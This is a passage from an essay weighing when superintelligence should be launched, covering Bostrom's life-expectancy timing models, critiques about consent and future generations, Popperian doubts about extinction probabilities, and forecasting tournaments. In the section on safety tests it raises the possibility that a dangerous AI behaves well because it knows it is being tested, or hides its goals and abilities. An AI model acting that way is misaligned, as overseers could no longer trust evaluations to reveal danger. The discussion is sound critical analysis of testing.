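In the first of these models, everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year before the launch and a 1 in 1,400 chance each year after a successful one. Meanwhile, safety research steadily lowers the risk that the launch will kill everyone. If that risk falls at a rate r, average life expectancy is highest when people launch at the moment the risk reaches

(1/40 − 1/1,400) / (1/40 + r)

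Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If it falls continuously at 10% a year, the formula puts the best moment at a risk of 0.0243 / 0.125, or about 19%, which it reaches after about nine and a half years. If it falls continuously at 50% a year, the best moment comes when it is about 4.6%, after nearly five years. Bostrom's table gives 9.4 and 3.9 years because he treats a 50% fall as halving the risk each year, which is a little faster.

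The effect of one more year of waiting on one person's life expectancy shows why. When the risk is 50% and falling at 10% a year, the wait lowers it by about five percentage points, which adds 70 years to her life expectancy (5% of 1,400), and she also lives through the year itself. But she has a 2.5% chance of dying while she waits and missing a 50% chance of 1,400 years, which takes away 17.5 years. So she should wait. When the risk is down to 19%, another year adds about 28 years and takes away about 28, so it is time to launch. Waiting until then gives her a life expectancy at the outset of about 900 years, compared with 700 with an immediate launch.

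These are some of the waiting times in Bostrom's table:

| Fall in risk each year | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

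People wait longest when safety improves at a moderate speed. If it improves very fast, they soon get most of the benefit of waiting. If it hardly improves, they gain little by waiting and may die first.

The formula is nearly the same as Binder's, but Binder's planner considers the risk of humanity dying out from other causes, perhaps 0.1% a year, while each person in Bostrom's model considers her own risk of death, 2.5% a year. So Bostrom's people are willing to launch at a much higher risk. Binder had warned in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that selfish actors who value their own survival have reason to accept larger gambles than would be best for humanity. Spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk. A technique that cut the danger from 60% to 15%, for example, might lead someone to launch who would otherwise have held back.

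### Two doubts about the numbers

Several readers thought the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary. Replacing it with a million years would shorten the wait by only about three months in the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls continuously at 10% a year. Once the potential gain is very large, making it larger raises the value of waiting for a safer launch as much as it raises the loss from dying first. One reader was therefore wrong to say that a million years would have made the model recommend launching immediately in all but extreme cases.

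The result changes more if the benefit is smaller. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life and did not otherwise improve it, people in the same example should wait about 20 years, until the risk was below 7%. So anyone who uses the model to argue for speed has to believe that superintelligence would defeat ageing or make life far better, not just improve medicine.

The average also doesn't show who would receive the treatment. Suppose only one person in ten lived 1,400 years, while the others lived as long as they do now. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years. The launch-or-never calculation would then justify a 77% risk of death, even though nine in ten people would bear that risk without living any longer.

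A more serious flaw is the model's death rate before launch. A 1 in 40 chance of dying each year for everyone, whatever their age, gives the right average remaining life, but it would mean about 205 million deaths a year, when the real number is about 62 million. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged and unlikely to die soon, so they would lose much less from a wait of a few years than the model implies.

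Over the next two decades, a death rate of about 1% a year for people now alive is closer to the truth. At that rate, the best moment in the example would come after about 18 years instead of nine and a half, and the risk by then would be about 8% instead of 19%. Bostrom's more elaborate models start from the example's higher death rate, so they probably recommend too much haste as well.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

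Many people care less about a year of life the further away it is. Bostrom allows for this by discounting later years at 3% a year. The 1,400-year life expectancy is then worth about 33 years and the ordinary 40-year one about 18, so the highest risk worth taking in the launch-or-never calculation falls from 97% to 44%. In the timing model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait increases from 9.4 to 11.3 years.

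If life after the launch would also be twice as good as it is now, the wait falls to 6.7 years. Even if life afterwards were infinitely good, people in this example would still wait about three and a half years for a better chance of living to enjoy it. When the improvement is very large, discounting favours an earlier launch rather than a later one, because impatient people want the benefits sooner.

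Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them immediately on tails. To allow for this, he uses a curve that health economists have fitted to people's choices, on which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before. The best wait is then 8.4 years, and people launch at a risk of about 21%. But on this curve, people are only slightly cautious. A good life twice as long is worth about 1.7 times as much, so you would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double the good life ahead of you. Anyone who would refuse that gamble has reason to wait longer than Bostrom recommends.

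### The old, the sick and the young

The best time to launch superintelligence depends on who you are. In the example where the risk falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with ten years left should want to launch at a risk of nearly 50%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that superintelligence is supposed to give everyone. Unless superintelligence would also make her life better, she loses nothing by waiting another year, so she should want to wait as long as the risk is falling and she is still young.

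Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick are badly off and have little time to wait, and poor people have less to lose and more to gain from a transformed world. He also argues that people in poor countries have less time left on average, because their lower life expectancy more than offsets their younger age.

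However, it isn't obvious that the old are worse off. A man of eighty has already had many more years than a girl of ten may ever get. Bostrom replies with a case in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless treated, and there is only one dose. He doubts that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because she has lived less so far. This seems right, but those two would die at the same age without the treatment, whereas an 80-year-old has already lived longer than a child who dies in a failed launch ever will.

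Bostrom also considers the view that about seventy years make a full life and further years add little. If so, people should wait significantly longer, because an early launch risks the normal lives of the young for extra years that matter less. Bostrom thinks this view only seems true because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The patients evidently valued their lives, but they were deciding about their own time, while an early launch also endangers the young. Bostrom accepts that a grandmother might prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake, but he thinks this roughly cancels out because they might prefer to hurry for hers.

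### Why hurry first and pause later?

The calculations so far assume that the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom expects safety research to advance rapidly once a system of human-level generality or beyond exists, because researchers can then study the system itself, test it in confinement and use it to help them. In a typical scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on.

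If the risk is 50% when the system is ready, the best choice in Bostrom's model is to pause for 1.3 years, which cuts the risk by nearly half, and launch at about 26%. At 5% a year, the rate this scenario assumes before the system exists, the same reduction would take over twelve years. Another year's work after the pause would lower the risk by only about one percentage point, which isn't enough to make up for the deaths and delay.

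Suppose the system is five years away, but people could choose to build it immediately. If they wait, the extinction risk will be about 39% when the system arrives and 20% after the pause. If they build it immediately, the risk will be 26% after the pause. In Bostrom's model, the best choice is to build it immediately, accepting six extra percentage points of extinction risk to save five years. When the risk starts at 80%, the best choice is to wait the full five years and then pause for 2.2 more.

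If the system is twenty years away, building it immediately is still the best choice in the model when the risk starts at 50%, although waiting would cut the risk at launch to about 10%. Two assumptions produce this result. With the exaggerated death rate, 39% of people now alive would die during the twenty years, compared with about one in seven at today's actual rate. The 3% discount makes a long life that begins in twenty years worth 45% less than one that begins now. With a 1% annual death rate and no discounting, building immediately and waiting would give about the same average result.

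The advice to hurry also assumes that the pause will happen. If people rush to build the system and launch it without pausing, the risk is 50%, compared with 39% if they take the five years and then launch without pausing. Bostrom thinks the pause with the fewest drawbacks is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, and he warns that badly designed pauses could do more harm than good. But he also says the leader is currently only a few months ahead, so a pause of 1.3 years would need its rivals' agreement. If they will not agree, his model gives a weaker reason to hurry.

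He also treats the launch as a single moment and assumes the system harms nobody before it, though he acknowledges that companies may release a system gradually. A system able to kill everyone after its release might also be able to do so during the months when researchers are studying it, in which case the pause would carry some of the risk it was meant to remove.

### Cures and tests

A cure for ageing that came before superintelligence would weaken the case for hurrying. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. For them, waiting fifty years to launch would carry less risk of death than waiting under ten years does today. When he assumes that everyone reaches the 1,400-year death rate as soon as the system is ready, the best pause when the initial risk is 50% lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3 years. With a discount rate of 1.5%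 instead of 3%, it lengthens to 14.9 years.

Bostrom models the pace of safety research in detail, but one reader complained that he does not estimate how likely such a cure is. Bostrom agreed that better medicine for ageing would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile, but said that technical progress had been slow. If existing AI can cure diseases during a pause, people lose less by waiting, and a longer pause makes sense.

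Safety tests would let people decide as they learn instead of fixing a date in advance. In the model that includes them, the risk when the system is ready is one of seven equally likely values from 1% to 99%, averaging 50%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so one with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. A test at the very beginning would lower the expected risk from 50% to about 20% if the system passed and raise it to about 80% if it failed.

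With tests, people launch the system earlier when it keeps passing and later when it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing raises the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, testing shortens the average wait by two years and slightly raises the risk, because people launch sooner after good results.

The model's tests may be more informative than any that researchers could actually run, because the model assumes that a dangerous system will usually fail them. A real one might behave well because it knows people are testing it. If the most dangerous systems were the best at passing, a run of good results would be a reason to worry. Amodei had said that everyone in Washington would know if a superhuman system existed, but Häggström replies that a superintelligence with goals contrary to ours might hide both its goals and its abilities.

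### Killing some people or risking everyone

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his models could also stand for the expected share of humanity that would die. A reader pointed out that if a 97% risk of death for everyone is equivalent to certain death for 97% of people, the launch-or-never model implies that it is acceptable to kill 97% of humanity so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years, a conclusion most people would find monstrous.

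Bostrom replied that the model shows only what raises life expectancy and leaves out how benefits are shared. He also said that letting technology progress may be morally different from killing people, even if the numbers are the same. A lottery in which most people die and a few live for centuries also leaves the survivors and the victims very unequal, which some people object to even when everyone had the same chance.

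The reader answered that the same problem affects the later models at lower percentages. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the timing model is when the risk reaches 32%. The average life expectancy from the start would be 774 years, and under the model it would be equally good to kill 32% of people and give the rest the long lives.

The distinction between killing people and letting technology progress helps Bostrom only a little, because a company that launches a system it believes has a 32% chance of killing everyone does more than let technology progress. The point about inequality is better, since a failed launch treats everyone alike. But it does so by killing everyone, whereas survivors of the lottery could have children and carry on. Anyone who cares even a little about what happens after their own death should therefore find the gamble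 worse than the lottery in this respect.

A little concern for future people changes the best launch date a great deal. The reader who objected to the footnote also adjusted the model so that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls continuously at 10% a year, they would wait about 20 years instead of nine and a half, lowering the risk of extinction at launch from 19% to about 7%. Their life expectancy would still be more than 800 years.

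The models also count a failed launch as no worse than death. Several readers objected that a badly designed superintelligence, or a few people in control of a well-designed one, might keep everyone else alive in misery. If a failure would be as bad as a success would be good, the highest risk worth taking in the launch-or-never calculation falls from 97% to about 49%. Bostrom mentions that people might survive a superintelligence with the wrong goals, but only as a reason to tolerate a higher chance of building one. That reasoning holds only if the survivors' lives would be worth living.

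### What do people want, and who asked them?

Häggström objects that hardly anyone has the preferences Bostrom's models assume. He thinks that if you asked ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to a thousand, most would find the question crazy rather than answer 95% or 1%. He also cares about future generations, whereas Bostrom discusses people's concern for others only when those others are already alive.

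Bostrom told one critic that voters and governments care mainly about current citizens and very little about people who might exist thousands of years from now. The critic replied that governments plan for nuclear waste to stay sealed for centuries, and that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone lived happily until they died. Bostrom answered that governments spend much less on such things than on the comfort of people now alive, and that they leave their successors large debts. This is true, but it shows only that people care less about future generations than about themselves, while his models assume that they do not care at all.

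Häggström suspects that limiting the analysis to existing people is a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom answer charges of recklessness by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. The suspicion is partly fair. Bostrom's title mentions existing people, and he says that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. But he also says without qualification that surgery is the "appropriate analogy", and he ends with a slogan about moving swiftly and then slowing down, which people can easily repeat without the condition that only existing people count. Häggström was especially worried that the paper would encourage Amodei to rush ahead, though Amodei has since endorsed pacing.

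Häggström's other complaint is about consent. A heart patient decides for herself whether to have the operation, but a few people could launch superintelligence on behalf of everyone. In a 2025 paper, he argued that launching it requires informed consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which even he finds somewhat excessive, but he thinks the agreement of a solid majority is a reasonable condition. Bostrom's paper does not mention consent, and Häggström calls this a sign of a "shockingly elitist mindset".

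Someone who wants to launch could reply that a refusal also binds people who did not choose it. A dying woman might gladly accept a 20% risk for a chance of a cure, and she will die if the majority refuses, so someone is overruled either way. But a surgeon needs permission to operate, not to refrain from operating, and a patient who wants a dangerous operation isn't entitled to have it performed on her neighbours too. If the majority refuses, it is protecting itself from a risk that she wants to impose on it.

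This reasoning supports Häggström, but it also suggests that a majority may not be enough. If 60% of people agree to a risk, the other 40% have not consented to it. About a quarter of the world's population is under fifteen, and most of them are too young to give informed consent, although they would lose the most years if a launch went wrong. Adults would need to understand what they were agreeing to, including a risk about which Verdon and Christiano disagree enormously.

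## Can anyone put a probability on extinction?

Bostrom assumes a risk of extinction in his models of when to launch superintelligence, and Jones says he made up the risks in his. Followers of Karl Popper doubt that anyone could estimate these risks much better.

### What Popper proved

Popper was briefly a communist in his youth, and came to distrust anyone who claimed to know where history was heading. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked "historicism", the belief that social scientists should predict the course of history by finding the laws or trends behind it. People who think they know what must come, he said, feel obliged to help it arrive and excuse the deaths along the way. His refutation has five steps:

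1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no science of history could support predictions in the way that physics does.
5. So historicism, which aims at such predictions, fails.

The argument depends mainly on step 2. Popper defends it on the grounds that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this with a Stone Age man who predicts that somebody will invent the wheel. When his friend asks what a wheel is, he has to describe the rim, the hub and the axle, and by then he has invented it.

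Popper's argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge will influence them. Social scientists can still predict what will happen under given conditions, for example that shops will run out of bread if a government forces bakers to sell it at a loss.

The argument also leaves more room for forecasts about technology than it seems to. You can predict that mathematicians will find a larger prime number than any now known without knowing which number it will be. Similarly, someone can think it likely that people will build a very capable AI without knowing how. Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher who used Popper's argument against longtermism in a 2020 essay, says that nobody in the year 1200 could have given the internet a low probability, because nobody could have thought of it. This is a good reason to suspect that any list of future dangers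 leaves out some of the worst, but people have already thought of engineered pandemics and hostile AI.

Popper's argument is not a reason to hurry either. If future discoveries are unpredictable, nobody can predict that people will find a defence in time, so Deutsch's case for speed also depends on his theory of how people solve problems.

### A hundred lives for $10,000

Masrani was criticising an early draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, in which an imaginary donor called Shivani considers spending her $10,000 on preventing a repressive world government. She thinks a world government has a 1% chance of arising within a century. She also guesses that $1 billion of well-chosen grants would make the average life under it 0.1% better, with a 0.1% chance that the improvement would last until the end of civilisation.

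Greaves and MacAskill assumed a quadrillion (10^15) future lives. A 1% chance that ten billion people per century will live on Earth for another billion years gives that figure. So the grants would do as much good as saving

1% × 0.1% × 0.1% × 10^15 = 10 million lives

and Shivani's $10,000, which is a hundred-thousandth of $1 billion, would save 100. At the draft's figure of $3,500 per life, malaria nets would save about three. Greaves and MacAskill also supposed that $1 billion could cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, in which case Shivani would save 100,000 lives by giving to AI safety.

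Masrani objects that the figure for nets comes from careful measurement, while "The Case for Strong Longtermism" assumes the others. Once both are expressed as "expected lives", a reader can easily forget the difference. Shivani's gift to prevent a bad world government would save a tenth of a life if each of her three percentages were ten times too high, and 100,000 lives if each were ten times too low. The figure for malaria nets lies between these two results, and no evidence shows which of them is closer to the truth.

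Masrani says that Greaves and MacAskill dropped the example when they revised the paper in 2021. The revised paper instead has six scenarios for the number of future lives, which Masrani calls making the same mistake six times. The original example had another flaw, because it compared the long-run effects of one gift with only the immediate effects of the other, although children saved from malaria also affect the future.

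Estimates of what bed nets achieve also involve some judgement, so they differ from estimates of extinction risk only in degree. Ben Chugg, who hosts a podcast with Masrani, accepts this in *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, but says that the more judgement an estimate involves, the more sceptical we should be.

Statisticians have a standard way of doing this. Suppose Shivani knows that charities save about one life per $10,000 on average, with a typical spread of three lives. She should then pull each new estimate towards one:

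adjusted estimate = 1 + w × (estimate − 1)

w = 3² / (3² + typical error²)

If the estimate for nets is three lives and the typical error is one life, the weight on the estimate (w) is 0.9 and the adjusted figure is 2.8 lives. If the estimate for preventing a bad world government is 100 lives and the typical error is 300, w is 0.0001 and the adjusted figure is 1.01, so a donor choosing between them should buy nets.

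However, this method assumes that no charity is thousands of times better than the average one, which many longtermists deny. If Shivani thought a gift had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 100,000 lives, that chance alone would be worth 100 lives. Another post with the same title as Masrani's essay, *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, accepts putting probabilities on such guesses but warns that opportunities this good are probably too good to be true. It recommends what the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky calls cluster thinking, which means judging a choice from several angles and limiting how much any one of them can count. Someone comparing malaria medicine in Nigeria with a model treaty on settling space would then ask about evidence and track records, and would not let the size of the future outweigh everything else.

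### Infinitely many futures

Masrani also makes a more ambitious claim, that nobody can calculate an expected value for the future at all. He argues that there are infinitely many possible futures, because in one somebody shouts "one", in another somebody shouts "two", and so on. He compares them to an endless row of balls, alternately white and black. Half the balls seem to be black, but if you rearranged the same balls so that two black ones followed each white one, two-thirds would seem to be black. If the black balls are futures in which humanity dies out, the chance of extinction depends on the order in which you list the futures, so it is meaningless.

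This shows only that you can't find a probability by counting when there are infinitely many cases. You can still give the cases different weights. If you toss a coin until it lands heads, you might need any number of tosses. But the chance of needing one is 1/2, the chance of needing two is 1/4, and so on, so the expected number is

(1 × 1/2) + (2 × 1/4) + (3 × 1/8) + … = 2

in whatever order you add the terms.

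Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that Masrani's argument would also rule out ordinary predictions. The host of a Christmas party can estimate how many guests will come even though somebody there might shout any number, because he can ignore what they shout. Someone estimating the risk of extinction can likewise ignore everything except whether anybody is left alive. *Thoughts on "A case against strong longtermism" (Masrani)* (MichaelA, 2021), a point-by-point reply, adds that Greaves and MacAskill's argument does not use infinity.

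Suppose there is a 1/2 chance that the future will contain two trillion lives, a 1/4 chance that it will contain four trillion, and so on without end. Each possibility adds a trillion to the expected total, so the total is infinite and cannot be used to compare two ways of helping. Greaves and MacAskill avoid this problem by using finite populations, but a longtermist who took every remote possibility seriously might not be able to.

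Masrani's best point here is that we have no basis for choosing the weights. We can estimate a coin's chances from its shape and past tosses, but we have no evidence as good for extinction. However, this repeats the complaint about invented probabilities, and the infinite row of balls does not strengthen it.

### Could anything count against longtermism?

Chugg compares the longtermist to an astrologer who predicts that struggle lies ahead and so can never be wrong. If someone doubts that a gift to AI safety will help, the longtermist can imagine a larger future. If the grants were a hundred times less likely to work than the draft assumed, Shivani's gift would still save 1,000 expected lives. If they were a million times less likely to work, the longtermist could offset this by assuming a future a million times larger.

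Calculations about extinction risk can lead to strange conclusions. The second *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* calculates that if we expect 10^24 future lives, it would be worth spending a full year of US national income to cut existential risk by five parts in a quadrillion, a change too small for any experiment to detect.

A longtermist's estimate of extinction risk limits how large a future they can expect. If Thorstad's opponents believe that humanity runs a 20% risk of extinction every century, they should expect it to last about five more centuries. At ten billion people per century, that makes 50 billion future lives instead of a quadrillion, and Shivani's gift to AI safety would save five lives instead of 100,000. Spending the same money on malaria nets would save about as many. So evidence about how long civilisation will last can count against strong longtermism, even if the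 evidence we have is poor. No experiment could refute the claim that future people matter, but this is also true of the claim that we should help the poor.

### Deciding without measurements

People often have to act without good probabilities. In *Expected Utility and the Case Against Strong Longtermism*, Zach Freitas-Groff argues that they can average the probabilities they consider possible. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 3% can treat it as 2%. He says averaging would undermine longtermism only if the chance of helping were much lower in the cases where the future is large. That may be so, because there is more risk to remove when the danger is high, but the future is short if the danger stays high.

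Freitas-Groff also doubts that giving up expected value would defeat longtermism. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that people who can't settle on one probability should judge each choice by the least favourable probability they consider reasonable. A regulator who thought a new AI system had a 0.1% to 10% chance of causing a catastrophe would treat the risk as 10%, which would make her more cautious. But a donor who followed the same rule might buy malaria nets instead of funding safety research, if the least favourable possibility was that the research achieves nothing.

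A government that lets AI developers carry on is acting as though the risk is low enough, even if nobody in it has written down a number. It does not need an exact figure, but it does need to judge whether the risk is high enough to change its decision. Chugg thinks that numbers for unknowable events give a false sense of security, and that people should instead expect their decisions to go wrong and be ready to correct them. Linch, commenting on his post, replies that it is easy to fool yourself with numbers but even easier without them.

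Max Daniel, then at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, objected that Popper's argument might also seem to rule out climate policy, since the temperature in 2100 depends on technologies that nobody has invented yet. In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* (2021), Masrani replies that climate scientists rely on physical laws, which always hold, while AI forecasters rely on trends, which can stop. His example of misusing a trend is *The Population Bomb*, a 1968 book that predicted mass famine in the 1970s by assuming that population would keep growing and technology would not improve.

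Masrani's warning about trends is fair, but it separates climate from AI less cleanly than he thinks. Physicists can estimate roughly how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, but not how much people will emit. Climate scientists therefore work out what would happen at several levels of emissions, and people who study AI can do the same for several rates of progress. Masrani calls many climate forecasts for eighty or a hundred years ahead basically meaningless. If he is right, a government is guessing whether or not it builds sea walls for 2100.

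An insurer that covers a new kind of rocket has few launches to count, so it too has to judge the risk from what it knows about rockets. After twenty launches it will have a much better idea, but nobody can learn the frequency of human extinction by watching it happen. No theory of when a capable AI system would turn on people is as well tested as the physics of carbon dioxide, either. These are good reasons to distrust any precise figure for the risk from AI, but they don't show that the risk is small.

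Preventing extinction also requires less foresight than Masrani suggests. MichaelA points out that longtermists mostly hope to influence the distant future through nearer events, such as a catastrophe this century. You don't need to know how people will live in 3000 to judge whether an engineered virus might kill everyone by 2050. Scott Alexander and the journalist Matthew Yglesias have both argued that the danger to people now alive and their children is reason enough to act. Lifland objects that if we don't count future generations, reducing existential risk is not much more cost-effective than the best ordinary charities. That objection may matter a lot to Shivani, but much less to a government that can afford both vaccines and safety rules.

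Chugg also wants to reduce the threat of nuclear war and pandemics, because they are problems however many people live in the future. But he still needs some idea of how likely these disasters are, and there is no record of past engineered pandemics to estimate from.

Popper's followers have a strong case against multiplying a tiny invented probability by an enormous invented future and treating the answer like a trial result. Their case is much weaker against rough estimates of dangers that people already understand fairly well, especially when a wide range of estimates would lead to the same decision.

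### How good are the forecasters?

Between 2011 and 2015, a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency showed that some people are consistently better than others at predicting world events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock called the best of them superforecasters. But the tournament's questions usually had answers within a year or so, and Masrani quotes Tetlock as saying there is no evidence that anyone can predict politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious.

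Tetlock later helped found the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked people to forecast much further ahead. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on particular dangers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed groups.

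In a forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament to examine whether scientific progress might lead into a more dangerous period, but warns that the forecasts are not necessarily correct.

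The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. They could not do this for 2100, so on the distant questions they rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. This gave participants a reason to think carefully about each other's opinions, but those opinions may all be wrong.

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on the 38 shorter-term questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. Their general record therefore gives no reason to prefer either group's figure for extinction.

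They did not do equally well on AI. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the scores that AI systems actually reached on three tests:

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
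| QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The three tests are not independent evidence, because the same advances in AI raised all the scores. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, run by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023, in which experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on tests such as MATH.

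These forecasters did not necessarily underestimate the chance of extinction, since a system can get better at mathematics without becoming more dangerous. But anyone who thought the risk was low because AI would improve slowly now has a reason to raise their estimate.

Accelerationists often cite failed prophecies of doom, such as the famines predicted in *The Population Bomb*. People who doubted what technology could do have also been wrong. In 2021, Masrani gave "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction. AGI here means AI with general abilities like a human's. Five years later, the employees who signed the letter on pacing asked the government to prepare for systems that could do AI research. The prediction may still prove wrong, but it was not nonsensical.

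Even an excellent record on short-term questions says little about very small probabilities. Tournaments often score people by the square of the gap between forecast and result. On average, a mistaken probability then costs a forecaster

(forecast − true probability)²

A forecaster who says 50% when the true probability is 60% loses 0.01 points. One who says 1% when it is 0.1% loses 0.000081 points, less than a hundredth as much, although her forecast is ten times too high. A forecaster's estimates of such small probabilities could be ten times too high or too low for years without anybody noticing.

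### From a forecast to a policy

In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability that AI will cause extinction. A car insurer can justify a probability by counting past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from well-tested physics. Neither method works for extinction through AI, which leaves only personal judgement. They think a democratic government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can check, and a forecaster's hunch can't be checked. They prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

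This objection is strong against expensive restrictions that depend on one particular estimate. It is weaker against restrictions in general, because a government that allows a dangerous technology also imposes a risk on people who disagree. They too could ask for reasons they can check, and nobody can show them that the risk is negligible.

The tournament's figures show only how likely people think extinction is, but a government also needs to know how much a particular policy would reduce the risk. If AI would prevent 30% of deaths, a year's delay has to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.23 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive. If the superforecasters' 0.38% is right, the delay would have to remove about 60% of the whole risk from AI, which is hard to believe. If the experts' 3% is right, it would have to remove about 8%, which is possible if researchers use the year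 well. For someone who counts all future people equally, even the superforecasters' figure could justify a delay, since on Bostrom's assumptions a cut of one part in a billion would be enough.

Accelerationists also need a probability. If Popper's argument shows that nobody can know that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, it also shows that Verdon can't know that the risk is "zero or near zero". If he declined to give any figure, he would have no grounds for claiming that going fast is safe.

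## Is it safer to prevent errors or to correct them quickly?

People have to decide how to protect themselves from a disaster even if nobody can say how likely it is. They can try to prevent dangerous mistakes, or they can expect mistakes and get quicker at noticing and fixing them. Many critics of longtermist caution think the second approach is safer.

### Deutsch on ignorance

David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that problems are inevitable, because our knowledge is always incomplete and each solution brings new problems. He also argues that they are soluble, because people with the right knowledge could do anything the laws of physics allow. He concludes that "all evils are caused by insufficient knowledge". For example, a king in 1500 could die of an infected cut that a week of antibiotics would cure today.

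*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an admiring essay, concedes that this may sound absurd, since it seems to blame ignorance for Hitler and Stalin. Deutsch accepts something close to that, telling John Horgan in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* that war, too, is an evil caused by lack of knowledge. Hitler's opponents did not know how to stop him sooner, but he also relied on skilled engineers and chemists, so knowledge contributed to the evil as well.

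Deutsch argues for speed because he thinks past civilisations collapsed for lack of knowledge that would have saved them, such as better farming, hygiene or weapons. In his view, more caution about new ideas would not have helped, because most of these civilisations already changed very little from one generation to the next. He calls the precautionary principle blind pessimism because people who follow it avoid whatever they do not know to be safe, as though staying as they are were safe.

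AIDS illustrates his point. Doctors first described the disease in 1981, and researchers found the virus within two years, partly because biologists had spent the 1970s studying similar viruses in animals. If governments had stopped that work as too risky, doctors would have understood much less about the epidemic when it came.

Deutsch also rejects forecasts such as that of the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave civilisation even odds of surviving this century, because our survival depends on what people will discover, which, as Popper argued, nobody can know in advance. But Deutsch does not predict that we will survive either. He describes optimism as a way of explaining failure, and says people fail because they "did not know enough, in time". The words "in time" matter because humanity could die out before solving a soluble problem.

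Scientists could keep learning from today's AI models while work on more powerful ones slowed, so the need for knowledge does not show that every kind of research should go at full speed. Deutsch's followers could reply that people learn some things about a dangerous machine only by building it. That is a good reason to build it if people could recover from the worst likely accident.

### Wildavsky on resilience

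The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a similar case from the study of risk. *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasts anticipation, in which a central authority predicts dangers and tries to prevent them, with resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers after they appear. Banning a risky medicine is anticipation, while a drug industry that can quickly develop medicines for new diseases is a form of resilience.

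Suppose a town has $10 million and can think of ten possible disasters. If it spends $1 million guarding against each and only one happens, $9 million has done nothing. If something happens that nobody thought of, the whole $10 million may have done nothing. Money kept in reserve, good hospitals and skilled people would help with almost any disaster, but some protections, such as a sea wall, have to be built in advance.

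Wildavsky also thought that people discover dangers by taking small risks. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a favourable review, describes a free society as one where many people make "small forays into the world" and some come to harm, so that everyone else learns what to avoid. Trying something is often the only way to prove it safe, so requiring that proof first amounts to what Wildavsky called "trial without error". *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on his work, quotes the phrase.

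Four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, Wildavsky denied in a letter headed *Trial Without Error* that it had refuted his thesis that "no risk is the highest risk of all". He wrote that accidents suggest risk is part of life. The American nuclear industry did learn from this one, and within the year it had set up a body to share safety lessons between plants. But the accident was a convenient case for him to defend, because it released little radiation.

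### Why a strong rule forbids everything

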